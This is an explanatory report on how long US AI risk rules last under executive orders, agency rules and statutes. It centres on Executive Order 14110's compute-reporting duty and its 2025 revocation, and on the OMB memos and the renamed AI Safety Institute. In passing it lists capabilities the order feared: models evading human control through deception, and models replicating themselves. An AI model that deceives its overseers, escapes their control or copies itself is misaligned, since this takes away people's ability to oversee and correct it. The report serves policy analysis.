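# How long AI risk rules last when set by executive order and when set by statute

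## How executive orders, agency rules and statutes are made and undone

Since 2023, governments in the United States have placed legal duties on the companies that train the most capable AI models. Presidents have acted by executive order, federal agencies by regulation and state legislatures by statute. One early duty, in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, lasted 448 days before a new president revoked the order. How long such a rule lasts depends a good deal on who holds power, but also on its legal form, because an order takes far less work to end than a regulation or a statute.

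Several of these rules apply only above a compute threshold, a set amount of training compute, meaning the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The threshold in US law is usually 10^26 operations. A single chip that does 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach it, and 10,000 such chips running at full speed would take about 116 days.

Lawmakers like compute thresholds because a developer can calculate training compute before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model's capabilities until it exists. Compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold exempts universities and small firms. But compute is only a proxy for danger. Better training methods get more capability out of the same compute, and the amount used doesn't indicate how people will use the model. A drawback of durable rules is that a threshold that made sense in one year may catch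 the wrong models a few years later.

### Executive orders

An executive order is a written directive from the president to federal agencies. The Constitution does not mention such orders, and no statute grants a general power to issue them. Richards (2021), in the Congressional Research Service guide *Executive Orders*, writes that the power is still widely accepted, as long as each order rests on either the president's own constitutional powers or power that Congress has delegated. For example, Harry Truman could order the desegregation of the armed forces in 1948 because the Constitution makes the president their commander in chief.

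Executive orders are harder to apply to private companies because they mostly govern officials and agencies. They usually affect private individuals "only indirectly", according to a 1957 House committee study quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2001). The leading case on this limit is the U.S. Supreme Court's 1952 decision in *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v Sawyer*. During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The steel companies sued and won. The Court found no authority for the seizure in the Constitution or in any statute, and Congress had considered and rejected seizure as a way of settling labour disputes five years earlier.

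Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurrence than on the majority opinion. Jackson reasoned that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action conflicts with the will of Congress. He placed the steel seizure in the weakest category.

A president who wants a private company to report on its AI models needs a statutory basis, a provision of a statute that gives the order its legal force. One candidate is the Defense Production Act, which lets the president give priority to defence-related contracts and allocate materials, services and facilities. Donald Trump used it in April 2020 to keep meat plants running during the pandemic, and Executive Order 14110 relied on it for its reporting duty. Even when an order has a statutory basis, a court can still consider whether it stays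 within what Congress granted. Richards notes that judges tend to give presidents more room on national security and foreign affairs than on domestic matters. In 1996 a federal appeals court struck down an order that barred the government from contracting with firms that permanently replaced lawful strikers. Courts could plausibly treat a reporting duty for AI developers as either a national security matter or a domestic one.

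An executive order stays in force after the president who signed it leaves office, but a successor can revoke it with a new order on the first day, for any reason and without consulting anyone. A challenger cannot contest the revocation directly under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the statute that governs how federal agencies make decisions, because the Supreme Court has held that the president's own actions are not directly reviewable under it. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) traces one small policy through four presidents. George H. W. Bush required federal contractors in April 1992 to tell employees that they need not join a union. Bill Clinton reversed that in February 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton in February 2001, and Barack Obama reversed Bush in January 2009.

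Congress can also cancel the legal effect of an order that rests on power Congress delegated, but the president who issued it will normally veto the measure. When the House voted in February 2026 to end Trump's tariffs on Canada, Semafor's *House Republicans rebel against Canada tariffs* (2026) described the vote as mostly symbolic, since overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

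Congress can also strengthen an order by ratifying it. In 1923 Warren Harding created a petroleum reserve in Alaska by executive order. He may have lacked authority over the submerged land inside it, but the Supreme Court later held that Congress had ratified the order in the act that made Alaska a state.

### Agency rules

An agency rule is a binding regulation that an executive agency issues under a power granted by statute. It can apply directly to private companies if the statute allows it. The agency normally publishes a proposal, takes public comments and then issues a final rule with an explanation. It normally has to repeat this process to withdraw a final rule.

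The U.S. Supreme Court explained what an agency must do to rescind a rule in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). Over about 60 rulemaking notices, the highway safety agency had imposed, amended, rescinded and reimposed a requirement for passive restraints, which are airbags or seatbelts that work without any action by the passenger. In 1977 the agency expected carmakers to put airbags in 60% of new cars. By 1981 it was clear that they planned to put automatic belts in about 99%, and that owners could easily detach most of those belts permanently. The agency concluded that the requirement would cost about $1 billion for little benefit, and rescinded it.

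Insurance companies sued the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration after it rescinded a rule requiring new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. The agency's defenders argued that courts should treat dropping a rule like declining to write one, which judges barely review. The Supreme Court disagreed in 1983, holding that rescinding a rule reverses the agency's own earlier judgment, so the agency must examine the relevant data and supply a "reasoned analysis" for the change. All nine justices faulted the agency for never considering the obvious alternative of requiring airbags alone, but they split five to four on whether it had adequately explained its doubts about the belts.

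This is a real but limited obstacle. The majority accepted that agencies do not make rules "to last forever", and that the agency could have suspended the requirement while it studied airbags. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the four partial dissenters, added that a change of administration is "a perfectly reasonable basis" for an agency to rethink its rules. An administration can usually repeal a rule if it justifies the change. The doctrine mostly delays the repeal, and it leaves a written record that opponents can attack.

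Undoing an agency policy can take years. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of University of California* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed the department's decision to end a programme that protected about 700,000 people, brought to the country as children, from deportation. The department announced the decision in September 2017, and in June 2020 the Court found its reasons inadequate. Officials had not considered keeping the protection from deportation while dropping the benefits attached to it, or weighed how far people had come to rely on the policy. The Court also did not let the department justify the decision with reasons it offered nine months later. The programme itself had begun as a memo and, as Ballotpedia points out, never went through rulemaking. The ruling left the department free to try again with a better explanation.

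It is unclear how long this protection will last. Pierce (2026) argues in *Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* that the current Court could weaken or even abandon it, partly because six justices stress the literal text of statutes and the strong version of the duty is hard to find in the APA's text.

### The Congressional Review Act

Congress has a quicker way to get rid of an agency rule. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, agencies submit new rules to Congress, which can pass a joint resolution of disapproval. Like any law, the resolution needs both chambers and the president's signature, but it can pass the Senate by a simple majority, without the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Congress can use this procedure for 60 legislative days after a rule is submitted. If it adjourns before those days run out, the next session gets a fresh 60, so a new Congress can overturn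 rules from the last months of the previous administration. The Congress that met in January 2025 could use the procedure on rules going back to August 16, 2024.

Presidents rarely sign resolutions overturning their own administration's rules. The Congressional Review Act therefore matters chiefly when the White House changes party and the new president's party also controls both chambers, according to the American Action Forum, a think tank that tracks these resolutions. Congress used the act once in 2001, 16 times in Trump's first term, three times in 2021 and 22 times in 2025, bringing the total to 42 by Ballotpedia's count (2025). Congress used it at least once more in April 2026.

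Nine of the 22 went beyond the act's usual scope. Three overturned waivers that let California set stricter vehicle emission standards, although the Senate parliamentarian and the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, had both concluded that the waivers were not rules. Six overturned federal land plans that the issuing agency had never submitted because it did not regard them as rules; the oldest dated from 2022. The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (2026) argues that the logic of this approach would let Congress reach as far back as 1996. Its co-author Richard Revesz is hardly neutral, since he ran the White House office that reviews regulations under Joe Biden, but the dates support the worry that old agency actions can now be overturned after the usual window has closed. Courts may yet narrow the practice. *Judge Decries 'Gamesmanship'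 In Nixing EPA Waiver Moves* (Goldberg, 2026) reported in September that a federal judge had ruled against the environmental agency's attempt to bring the California waivers under the act.

Disapproval also restricts an agency more than an ordinary rescission does, because the agency may never again issue a rule that is "substantially the same" unless Congress specifically authorizes it. A later president, by contrast, can quickly reissue a revoked executive order. How similar a new rule must be to fall under the ban remains unsettled. The Regulatory Review describes one decision, from the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, as a narrow reading of the ban. *Appeals court to reconsider key Congressional Review Act prohibition* (Guillén, 2026) describes as "expansive" a panel ruling that a full appeals court agreed in August to reconsider.

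### Statutes

A statute is a law passed by a legislature. A federal statute needs a majority in both chambers of Congress and the president's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. In practice, most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. A statute can bind anyone, including private companies, within constitutional limits, and a new president cannot revoke it.

A statute ends only if another law repeals it, a court strikes it down, or it expires under a sunset clause, which ends the law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Courts rarely strike down statutes, but in 1998 the Supreme Court struck down the Line Item Veto Act, which let presidents cancel individual provisions of a bill, even though Congress and the president had both agreed to the act. Federal law can also displace state statutes, which is called preemption.

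A statute can also weaken without being amended or repealed, most simply when officials stop enforcing it. In *State Farm*, Rehnquist wrote that a new administration "may not refuse to enforce laws of which it does not approve". That principle is hard to use in court because the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to bring an enforcement action. The programme in *Regents* fell outside this rule because it provided benefits as well as withholding enforcement. If an agency quietly stopped pursuing late reports from AI developers, the case would probably be more like *Heckler*.

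Congress can also weaken a rule or statute by withholding money. A duty to report achieves little if Congress doesn't fund staff to read the reports. In 1979, while the passive-restraint standard was pending, the House voted overwhelmingly to bar the agency from spending money to administer it unless car buyers could choose manual belts instead. Courts can also weaken a law through interpretation. The ban on reissuing disapproved rules has had the same wording since 1996, but its force depends on whether judges settle on a narrow or broad reading.

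### What it means for a rule to last

A rule's text, the legal duty it creates, and the institutions and habits that people build on it can last for very different lengths of time, so the durability of each has to be assessed separately.

The text of an executive order is the easiest part to date. Obama's 2009 order on the federal government's energy use stood until March 2015, when he revoked it and expanded the policy in a broader climate order.

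A rule can remain in the regulations for much longer than anyone has to obey it. The 1977 passive-restraint standard was there for about four years. Its first deadline, for large cars, was model year 1982. The agency postponed that to September 1982, then rescinded the requirement in 1981, before any carmaker had to install anything. The industry had still spent much of those four years preparing to comply.

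Institutions and habits can help the policies in an executive order last. In 1981 Ronald Reagan ordered agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of their rules before issuing them. Bill Clinton replaced that order in 1993 but kept many of its basic features, and his order still governs White House review of regulations.

Making a rule last longer does not make it better. In the early 1970s, the same car safety standard let manufacturers comply for a time by installing an ignition interlock, which kept a car from starting until its occupants buckled their seat belts. Most carmakers chose the interlock for the coming model year, but drivers hated it, and in 1974 Congress barred safety standards from requiring the device or allowing it as a means of compliance.

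## The compute-reporting duty in Executive Order 14110

Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Most of it instructed federal agencies to do things such as write guidelines for AI developers and assess how AI could endanger critical infrastructure. Section 4.2 also created a reporting duty for private companies. They had to give the government information, but they didn't need its permission to train or release a model, and the section gave officials no power to stop them.

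### What companies had to report

The order, published in the Federal Register (2023), gave the secretary of commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The definition covered AI models that learn from broad data, contain at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and work across a wide range of contexts. A model also had to be very good at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify to that level. These tasks included helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model with safeguards against these uses still counted if it had the capability.

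Companies covered by the duty had to report any training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company protected those weights. Weights are the parameters that determine a model's outputs, so anyone who copies them has effectively stolen the model.

Companies also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately look for flaws and dangerous behaviour, and describe what they had done in response. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards, had 270 days to produce guidance for such tests. Until then, the duty covered only tests "that the company has conducted" on whether a model could make biological weapons easier to develop or acquire, find and exploit software vulnerabilities,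 use software to influence real or virtual events, or replicate itself. A developer that had never tested for biological weapons therefore had no results to report on that subject.

A separate duty applied to large computing clusters, which are groups of machines that work together. Any person or organization that acquired, built or possessed one had to report its existence, location and total computing power, even if they never trained a model there.

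Section 4.2 also required the department to propose rules that would make American cloud providers report when a foreign customer used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. This part relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and a national emergency declared in 2015 over cyberattacks. The duties on developers and cluster owners relied on the Defense Production Act.

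### The interim thresholds

Because a company can't test a model against the definition of a dual-use foundation model before training it, the order told the commerce secretary to define technical conditions for reporting and to update them regularly, in consultation with the secretaries of state, defense and energy and the director of national intelligence. Until the secretary did so, three compute thresholds applied:

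- For any model, the threshold was more than 10^26 operations of training compute.
- For a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, it was more than 10^23 operations.
- A cluster counted if its machines sat in a single data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for AI training.

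Running at its theoretical maximum, a cluster at the reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second would take 10^6 seconds, or 11.6 days, to train a model at the 10^26-operation threshold. Real clusters never sustain that maximum, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. At 40% utilisation, a plausible figure for a large training run, the same model would take about 29 days. If each chip performed 10^15 operations per second, the cluster would contain 100,000 chips.

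Clusters below the reporting limit could also produce such a model, but more slowly. A cluster running for 90 days at 40% utilisation needs a theoretical maximum of about 3.2 × 10^19 operations per second, a third of the limit, to reach 10^26 operations. The developer would have had to report the model even though the cluster's owner didn't have to report the cluster. The cluster duty was most useful for giving the government early notice of unusually large sites, whatever their owners planned to do with them.

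The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower than the general one, presumably because specialized biology models are much smaller than general ones and could still help someone design a pathogen. A cluster at the limit would pass 10^23 operations in 17 minutes at full speed. A hundred chips of the same kind would pass it in 29 days at 40% utilization. A well-funded university laboratory could do that, so this threshold could have covered a much wider group than the handful of companies that could afford 10^26 operations.

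### The survey and the proposed rule

On January 26, 2024, two days before the order's 90-day deadline, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models. Their answers were the first reports that the order compelled. The bureau didn't have to write a regulation first, because the Defense Production Act lets the president collect information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise".

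The order required information "on an ongoing basis", which a single survey could not provide. The bureau published a proposed rule for regular reports in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11, 2024, 317 days after Biden signed the order. The public could comment on it until October 11.

Under the proposal, developers and cluster owners would email the bureau in the middle of January, April, July and October. They would have to say whether they had trained a model above the threshold or acquired a large enough cluster, or planned to do either in the next six months. The bureau would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. It would have 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to follow-up questions. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop.

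The proposal applied to US citizens, permanent residents, organizations formed under US law (including their foreign branches) and anyone in the United States. It kept the general threshold for models but changed the other conditions.

| Condition | Order of October 2023 | Proposed rule of September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Any model | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
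| Location of a cluster's machines | A single data centre | No condition |
| Network speed within a cluster | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Computing power of a cluster | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second, without sparsity |

Dropping the single-site condition would bring in clusters that span several data centres, so an owner could not avoid the rule by splitting the machines between two buildings. Raising the minimum network speed would exclude clusters with slower links, which are less suited to training one large model. The words "without sparsity" mean that computing capacity is measured without a chip feature that skips some multiplications by zero and can double a chip's advertised speed.

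The proposal also specified how to count operations. AI chips mostly multiply two numbers and add the result to a third, and the bureau would count that as two operations. A developer that treated it as one could train a model with 1.8 × 10^26 operations and count only 0.9 × 10^26, just under the threshold.

The bureau also proposed widening what companies would have to report. The order listed training activities, model weights and red-team results. The proposal repeated these and added "other information" about safety, reliability or risks to national security. The bureau attributed this fourth category to section 4.2 as well, although the order's text contains no such item. Its questions could also go beyond all four topics, so a company could tell from the proposal whether it had to report, but not everything it might have to disclose.

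*Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), written for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, objected to the use of compute thresholds. The rule was still a proposal in mid-November 2024, according to its entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). The department never issued a final rule. Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, 101 days after the comment period closed.

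The quarterly duty therefore never bound anyone. The only demand for information that companies faced was the survey, which came 360 days before the revocation.

Finishing the rule would have made the duty harder to remove, though perhaps not by much. The proposal cited the Defense Production Act as well as the order, so a final rule could plausibly have stayed in force after the order ended, until the department withdrew it through another rulemaking. But the rule would have come late enough for the new Congress to overturn it under the Congressional Review Act, and the department could not then have simply reissued it.

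### What is known about the reports

The Defense Production Act keeps survey answers confidential unless the president determines that withholding them would harm the national defence. This protects trade secrets but makes the duty hard for outsiders to evaluate. There seems to be no public count of how many companies answered the survey, and the bureau did not describe the answers when it proposed the quarterly rule.

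In the proposal, the bureau estimated that "between zero and 15" companies were above the thresholds for models and clusters, all of them well-resourced technology companies. That range is strangely wide, since the bureau had surveyed the industry eight months earlier, and it may have been a way to avoid revealing what companies had said. The bureau expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year across all respondents. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time.

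Few if any of these companies could have had a finished model to report. The bureau wrote in September 2024 that the 10^26 threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", citing a list of large models that Epoch AI, a research group, had published that April. No publicly known model appears to have crossed the threshold while the order was in force, although the evidence for its last four months is thinner.

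The duty still had a purpose because it covered planned models as well as finished ones. A company preparing its first training run above 10^26 operations had to report the plan and explain how it would protect the model's weights. It also had to report any computing cluster above a set capacity. Officials could therefore learn about the first very large models before companies trained them. The revocation came at about the time this advance notice would have started to matter.

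### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

The reporting duty was based on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to organize industry for the Korean War. Section 705 lets the president demand reports and records from any person "as may be necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to enforce or administer the act. The power explicitly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. Presidents have delegated it to the Commerce Department, which uses it to survey whole industries about matters such as employment, supply chains, finances and research.

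In its September 2024 proposal, the bureau defended its use of the power. It said that manufacturers already put AI into military aircraft, signals intelligence equipment and cybersecurity software, and that more capable models would make these products better. It added that other countries were trying to do the same, so the government might need to encourage the development of certain models, and it couldn't judge whether to do so without knowing which companies were building them.

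The bureau also argued on safety grounds that the armed forces couldn't rely on a model that behaved unpredictably or that an enemy could disable or manipulate, so officials needed test results and details of each company's security. It said they also needed to know about dangerous capabilities, because adversaries might steal or misuse the models and the defence industry would have to prepare for that.

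The argument about supply is the closest to the usual case for an industrial survey. The argument about misuse is less like it, because it treats AI models partly as a threat for industry to defend against. The misuse argument also supports the most unusual questions, such as whether a model can replicate itself.

Mehra (2025) argued against the order in *Executive Orders on AI*. Ashley Mehra was a Yale law student writing for the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University. She accepted that section 705 is broad and that Biden had "plausibly derived" the disclosure requirements from it, but objected that the power exists only to carry out the rest of the act, which is meant to ensure that the country has the goods and services it needs for defence.

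Mehra also cited earlier presidents' use of the act. Harry Truman and Dwight Eisenhower used it to prioritize defence contracts and expand production, Gerald Ford to speed up the Trans-Alaska Pipeline, and Trump to get ventilators made during the pandemic. In each case, the country needed more of something tangible. AI wasn't in short supply, she argued, and Biden's order seemed designed to gather information for future regulation.

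Mehra expected judges to be sceptical as well. The 1996 ruling against Bill Clinton's order on replacing strikers required a clear "nexus" between a president's order and the purposes of the statute behind it. Courts might also apply the major questions doctrine, under which they hesitate to find that Congress has handed over a power of great economic or political significance. She acknowledged that courts had mostly used the doctrine against agency regulations, and that a challenger would have to persuade them to extend it to an executive order.

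The argument about history is weaker than it looks, because most of her examples come from Title I of the act, which covers priority contracts, or Title III, which pays for new production. Under Title I, the president must find that a material is scarce and essential to the national defence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The text of section 705 has no such condition, and it would be odd if it did, since the government may need a survey to find out whether something is scarce.

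Mehra also quoted passages from the order about discrimination, the labelling of AI-generated content and the displacement of workers. These would be poor grounds for using a defence statute, but section 4.2 didn't mention any of them or require companies to report on them.

Her point about the link to defence is harder to answer. If studying industry justified any question about any technology that the armed forces might use, section 705 would have almost no limits. The January 2024 survey was probably within the section's limits, because it was a one-off request to companies in an industry that plainly matters to defence. The quarterly rule would have been easier to challenge, because it had no end date and its "other information" category could have let the bureau ask for almost anything about safety.

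The two sides disagreed less than the criticism suggests. Mehra thought courts would probably defer to a president who made AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. Section 4.2 already required developers to report how they protected their models from sophisticated attackers. A president could resolve much of her objection by keeping only the security requirements and citing the foreign threat as the reason for them.

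No court appears to have ruled on the question before Trump revoked the order. The companies had little reason to sue, because the survey was confidential and the maximum fine for refusing to provide information under the act is $10,000, which is trivial for a company that can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations.

### The expiry of the statutory basis

Even without the revocation, the reporting duty could have lost its legal basis in the autumn of 2025. The Defense Production Act has had a sunset clause since 1950, and Congress has reauthorized its provisions at least 53 times. The U.S. Code's *Termination of chapter* exempts a few sections, including the one on reviewing foreign takeovers of American companies, but not Section 705, so the power to demand information expires with most of the act.

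The Defense Production Act expired on September 30, 2025, and Congress did not renew it until November. The November law extended it only to January 30, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025). In December, the annual defence authorization act extended it again, to September 30, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

Congress has since added another ten weeks. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) replaced September 30 with December 11, 2026. Trump signed the funding bill containing these extensions on September 2, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists defence production among the authorities that the signed act extended. Section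 705 is therefore in force again, but only until December 11.

Even if Executive Order 14110 had still been in force in October 2025, the department would have had no power under section 705 to demand new reports. It would have had to wait for Congress or find another statutory basis. The act also lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War. Mehra notes that George H. W. Bush issued an executive order during the war to reproduce some of the act's provisions. A similar order would be a doubtful basis for a reporting duty on private companies, because a president has much less independent authority over them than over the conduct of a war.

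The DPA Modernization Act of 2026, now before Congress, would extend the Defense Production Act to September 30, 2031, and raise the maximum fine for refusing to provide information to $100,000. It would also create a subcommittee to study how technologies such as AI affect the national defence. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service. Unless Congress passes this bill or another extension, section 705 will lapse again on December 11.

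## What the January 2025 revocation ended and what outlasted it

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. He did so through Executive Order 14148, which cancelled 78 of Joe Biden's orders and memoranda, according to the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. The AI order is item (ggg) in the list published in the Federal Register (2025).

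Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. The text in the Federal Register (2025) revokes nothing by name, and its section 5 refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110". Many accounts wrongly credit Executive Order 14179 with that revocation, an easy mistake because its opening paragraph says it "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives".

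Revoking an order ends the president's instructions to agencies but doesn't cancel the memos, proposed rules and offices they have already created under it, so someone has to decide what to do with each one. Section 3(b) of the revoking order, Executive Order 14148, told two White House advisers to review all such actions and to rescind, replace or amend them where appropriate. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* therefore slightly overstates the point when it says the repeal "did not address the agency actions taken under the order". The section 3(b) review covered dozens of subjects, from climate to immigration, while Executive Order 14179 started a review for AI alone.

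The president's advisers on science, on national security, and on AI and cryptocurrency had to carry out this review with the agencies. If an action could get in the way of "America's global AI dominance", the agency had to suspend, revise or rescind it, or propose doing so, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". That condition protected anything a statute required. The only existing documents for which Trump set a specific deadline were the budget office's two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI, which the office had to revise within 60 days.

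### The reasons Trump gave

Trump gave no reason specific to AI in Executive Order 14148. He wrote that the previous administration had embedded "deeply unpopular, inflationary, illegal, and radical practices" in federal agencies, then discussed diversity programmes, the border and climate policy. The 2024 Republican platform had been more direct, promising to repeal a "dangerous" order that "hinders AI innovation, and imposes radical left-wing ideas", according to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026). In Executive Order 14179, Trump made milder versions of both complaints, writing that existing policies were barriers to innovation and that AI systems should be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

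Neither complaint fits the reporting duty very well, because the duty involved little paperwork and no questions about social policy. Supporters of the revocation could reply that the reports were groundwork for heavier regulation, which was also Ashley Mehra's worry. Trump didn't need to give that or any other reason to revoke the order.

### The reporting duty

The duty to report on large models and computing clusters ended when the order was revoked. The revocation could not undo the disclosures companies had already made to the Commerce Department in the 2024 survey, but it removed the instruction to keep collecting them.

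The government kept its power to demand information from AI developers after the revocation. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which grants that power, was still in force in January 2025, and Executive Order 14148 expressly preserves the authority that statutes give to departments. The earlier delegation of the survey power to the Commerce Department also stood, because the order's revocation list contains nothing from before Biden's inauguration. The department could therefore have sent the same questions to the same companies the next morning. It appears not to have done so, and the statute did not require it to.

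### The rules for agencies' own use of AI

Biden's order also directed the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, to write guidance on federal agencies' own use of AI. OMB's memorandum M-24-10, issued on March 28, 2024, required agencies to appoint chief AI officers and publish inventories of their AI systems. It also required them to adopt minimum practices, such as testing a system before using it, for AI that could affect people's safety or rights. Agencies generally had to stop using any such system that didn't meet these practices by December 1, 2024.

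OMB replaced the memo on April 3, 2025, ten days after Trump's deadline. By then the minimum practices had bound agencies for 123 days. In a White House (2025) announcement, Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" for the government's slow adoption of AI.

OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), the replacement memo known as M-25-21, kept much of the old structure. Agencies still need a chief AI officer, an annual public inventory and minimum practices for risky uses. The new memo merges the old, separate categories of AI that affects rights and AI that affects safety into "high-impact" AI, which covers any system whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test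 it under conditions close to real use and assess its likely effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. Agencies had 365 days to document that they were following the minimum practices, and they must safely discontinue any high-impact use that does not comply.

Small pilot projects are exempt from these practices if the chief AI officer certifies them. The officer can also waive a requirement for a particular system after finding that compliance would increase overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, renew it annually and publish a summary. The Federation of American Scientists describes the new memo as similar to the old one, but more flexible and more dependent on each agency's choices.

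So federal employees kept working under roughly the same rules, but an agency that had missed the December 2024 deadline now had until April 2026 to show that it was complying.

### How far the statutes forced a replacement

Two statutes required much of what outlasted the revocation. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue a memorandum on agencies' use of AI within 270 days and to update it every two years for a decade. The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 required agencies to inventory their uses of AI, and required OMB to ensure that AI contracts protect privacy, civil rights and government data. Both texts appear in Title 40 of the U.S. Code.

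OMB changed the memo's stated legal basis when it changed the memo. A footnote in OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites both statutes, along with Executive Order 14110 "directing the publication of this memorandum". The matching footnote in M-25-21 drops the order and adds that the 2020 act "required the issuance of this memorandum". Biden's OMB had made this change somewhat easier by keeping the 2020 act's definition of AI when members of the public asked it to match the memo's definition to the order's, as OMB (2024) explained in its response to comments.

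The statutes therefore gave OMB a good reason to replace M-24-10 instead of withdrawing it, but they explain less about the replacement's timing and content. The act didn't require an update until March 2026, almost a year after OMB issued the replacement in April 2025. The act also requires much less than OMB wrote. The memorandum has to "recommend approaches" for removing barriers to AI while protecting civil liberties, and to "identify best practices" for dealing with discriminatory effects. OMB could have met these requirements with brief advice. Congress never required it to make agencies test high-impact systems or shut down the ones that fail.

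A better explanation for why Trump's appointees kept the minimum practices may be that the practices partly continued his own earlier policy. In December 2020 he signed Executive Order 13960, which set principles for trustworthy AI in government. Biden left it in place, and in the 2022 act Congress told OMB to consider those principles when writing its guidance. M-25-21 cites the order repeatedly.

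The history of M-24-10 also shows that a statutory requirement can have little effect when officials ignore it. The statute's 270-day deadline passed in September 2021. In late 2022, Senator Rob Portman was still urging OMB to issue the guidance "swiftly", according to ExecutiveGov. OMB published a draft in November 2023, two days after Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The order gave OMB 150 days to issue the final memo, and OMB issued it on the last day, two and a half years after the statutory deadline.

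The ten years of required updates start from the first memo, so OMB's delay in issuing it moved the end of the duty from 2033 to 2036. Agencies must publish plans for complying with the memo every two years over the same period. Steptoe's *Administration Releases Guidance on Federal Use of AI* gives 2036 as the end date in M-24-10, and M-25-21 has the same date. Other parts of the two statutes expire much sooner. The 2020 act's AI Center of Excellence, an advisory programme in the agency that manages federal buildings and purchasing, lost its statutory basis in December 2025. The contract provisions of the 2022 act end in December 2027.

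### The AI Safety Institute and its new names

The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Biden's order had directed NIST to write guidance on testing AI models but didn't mention an institute, and Congress hadn't passed a law creating one. The institute's legal position was therefore weaker than that of the OMB memo M-24-10, and the revocation seemed to leave it without a purpose.

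The US AI Safety Institute stayed open after the revocation, though its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. By August 2024 it had signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave its staff access to the companies' models before and after release. These agreements didn't depend on the order's reporting duty.

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. The old institute had focused on understanding AI risks and advising on how to reduce them. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) predicted that the renamed centre would focus more on the potential of commercial systems while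 continuing safety evaluations. FedScoop described the centre's primary role as "more or less the same".

The daily work of testing models stayed much the same, but CAISI's mission changed. The Commerce Department told it to ensure American dominance of international AI standards and to represent US interests against foreign regulation. The centre also had to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Those examples do not include models that evade human control, which Biden's order had listed among its dangers.

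More companies now let the government test their models than did under Biden. In May 2026 the centre, renamed CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the earlier ones to fit its new directions. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards so that evaluators could see what the models could do. An executive order of June 2026 also gave the centre a role in pre-release testing.

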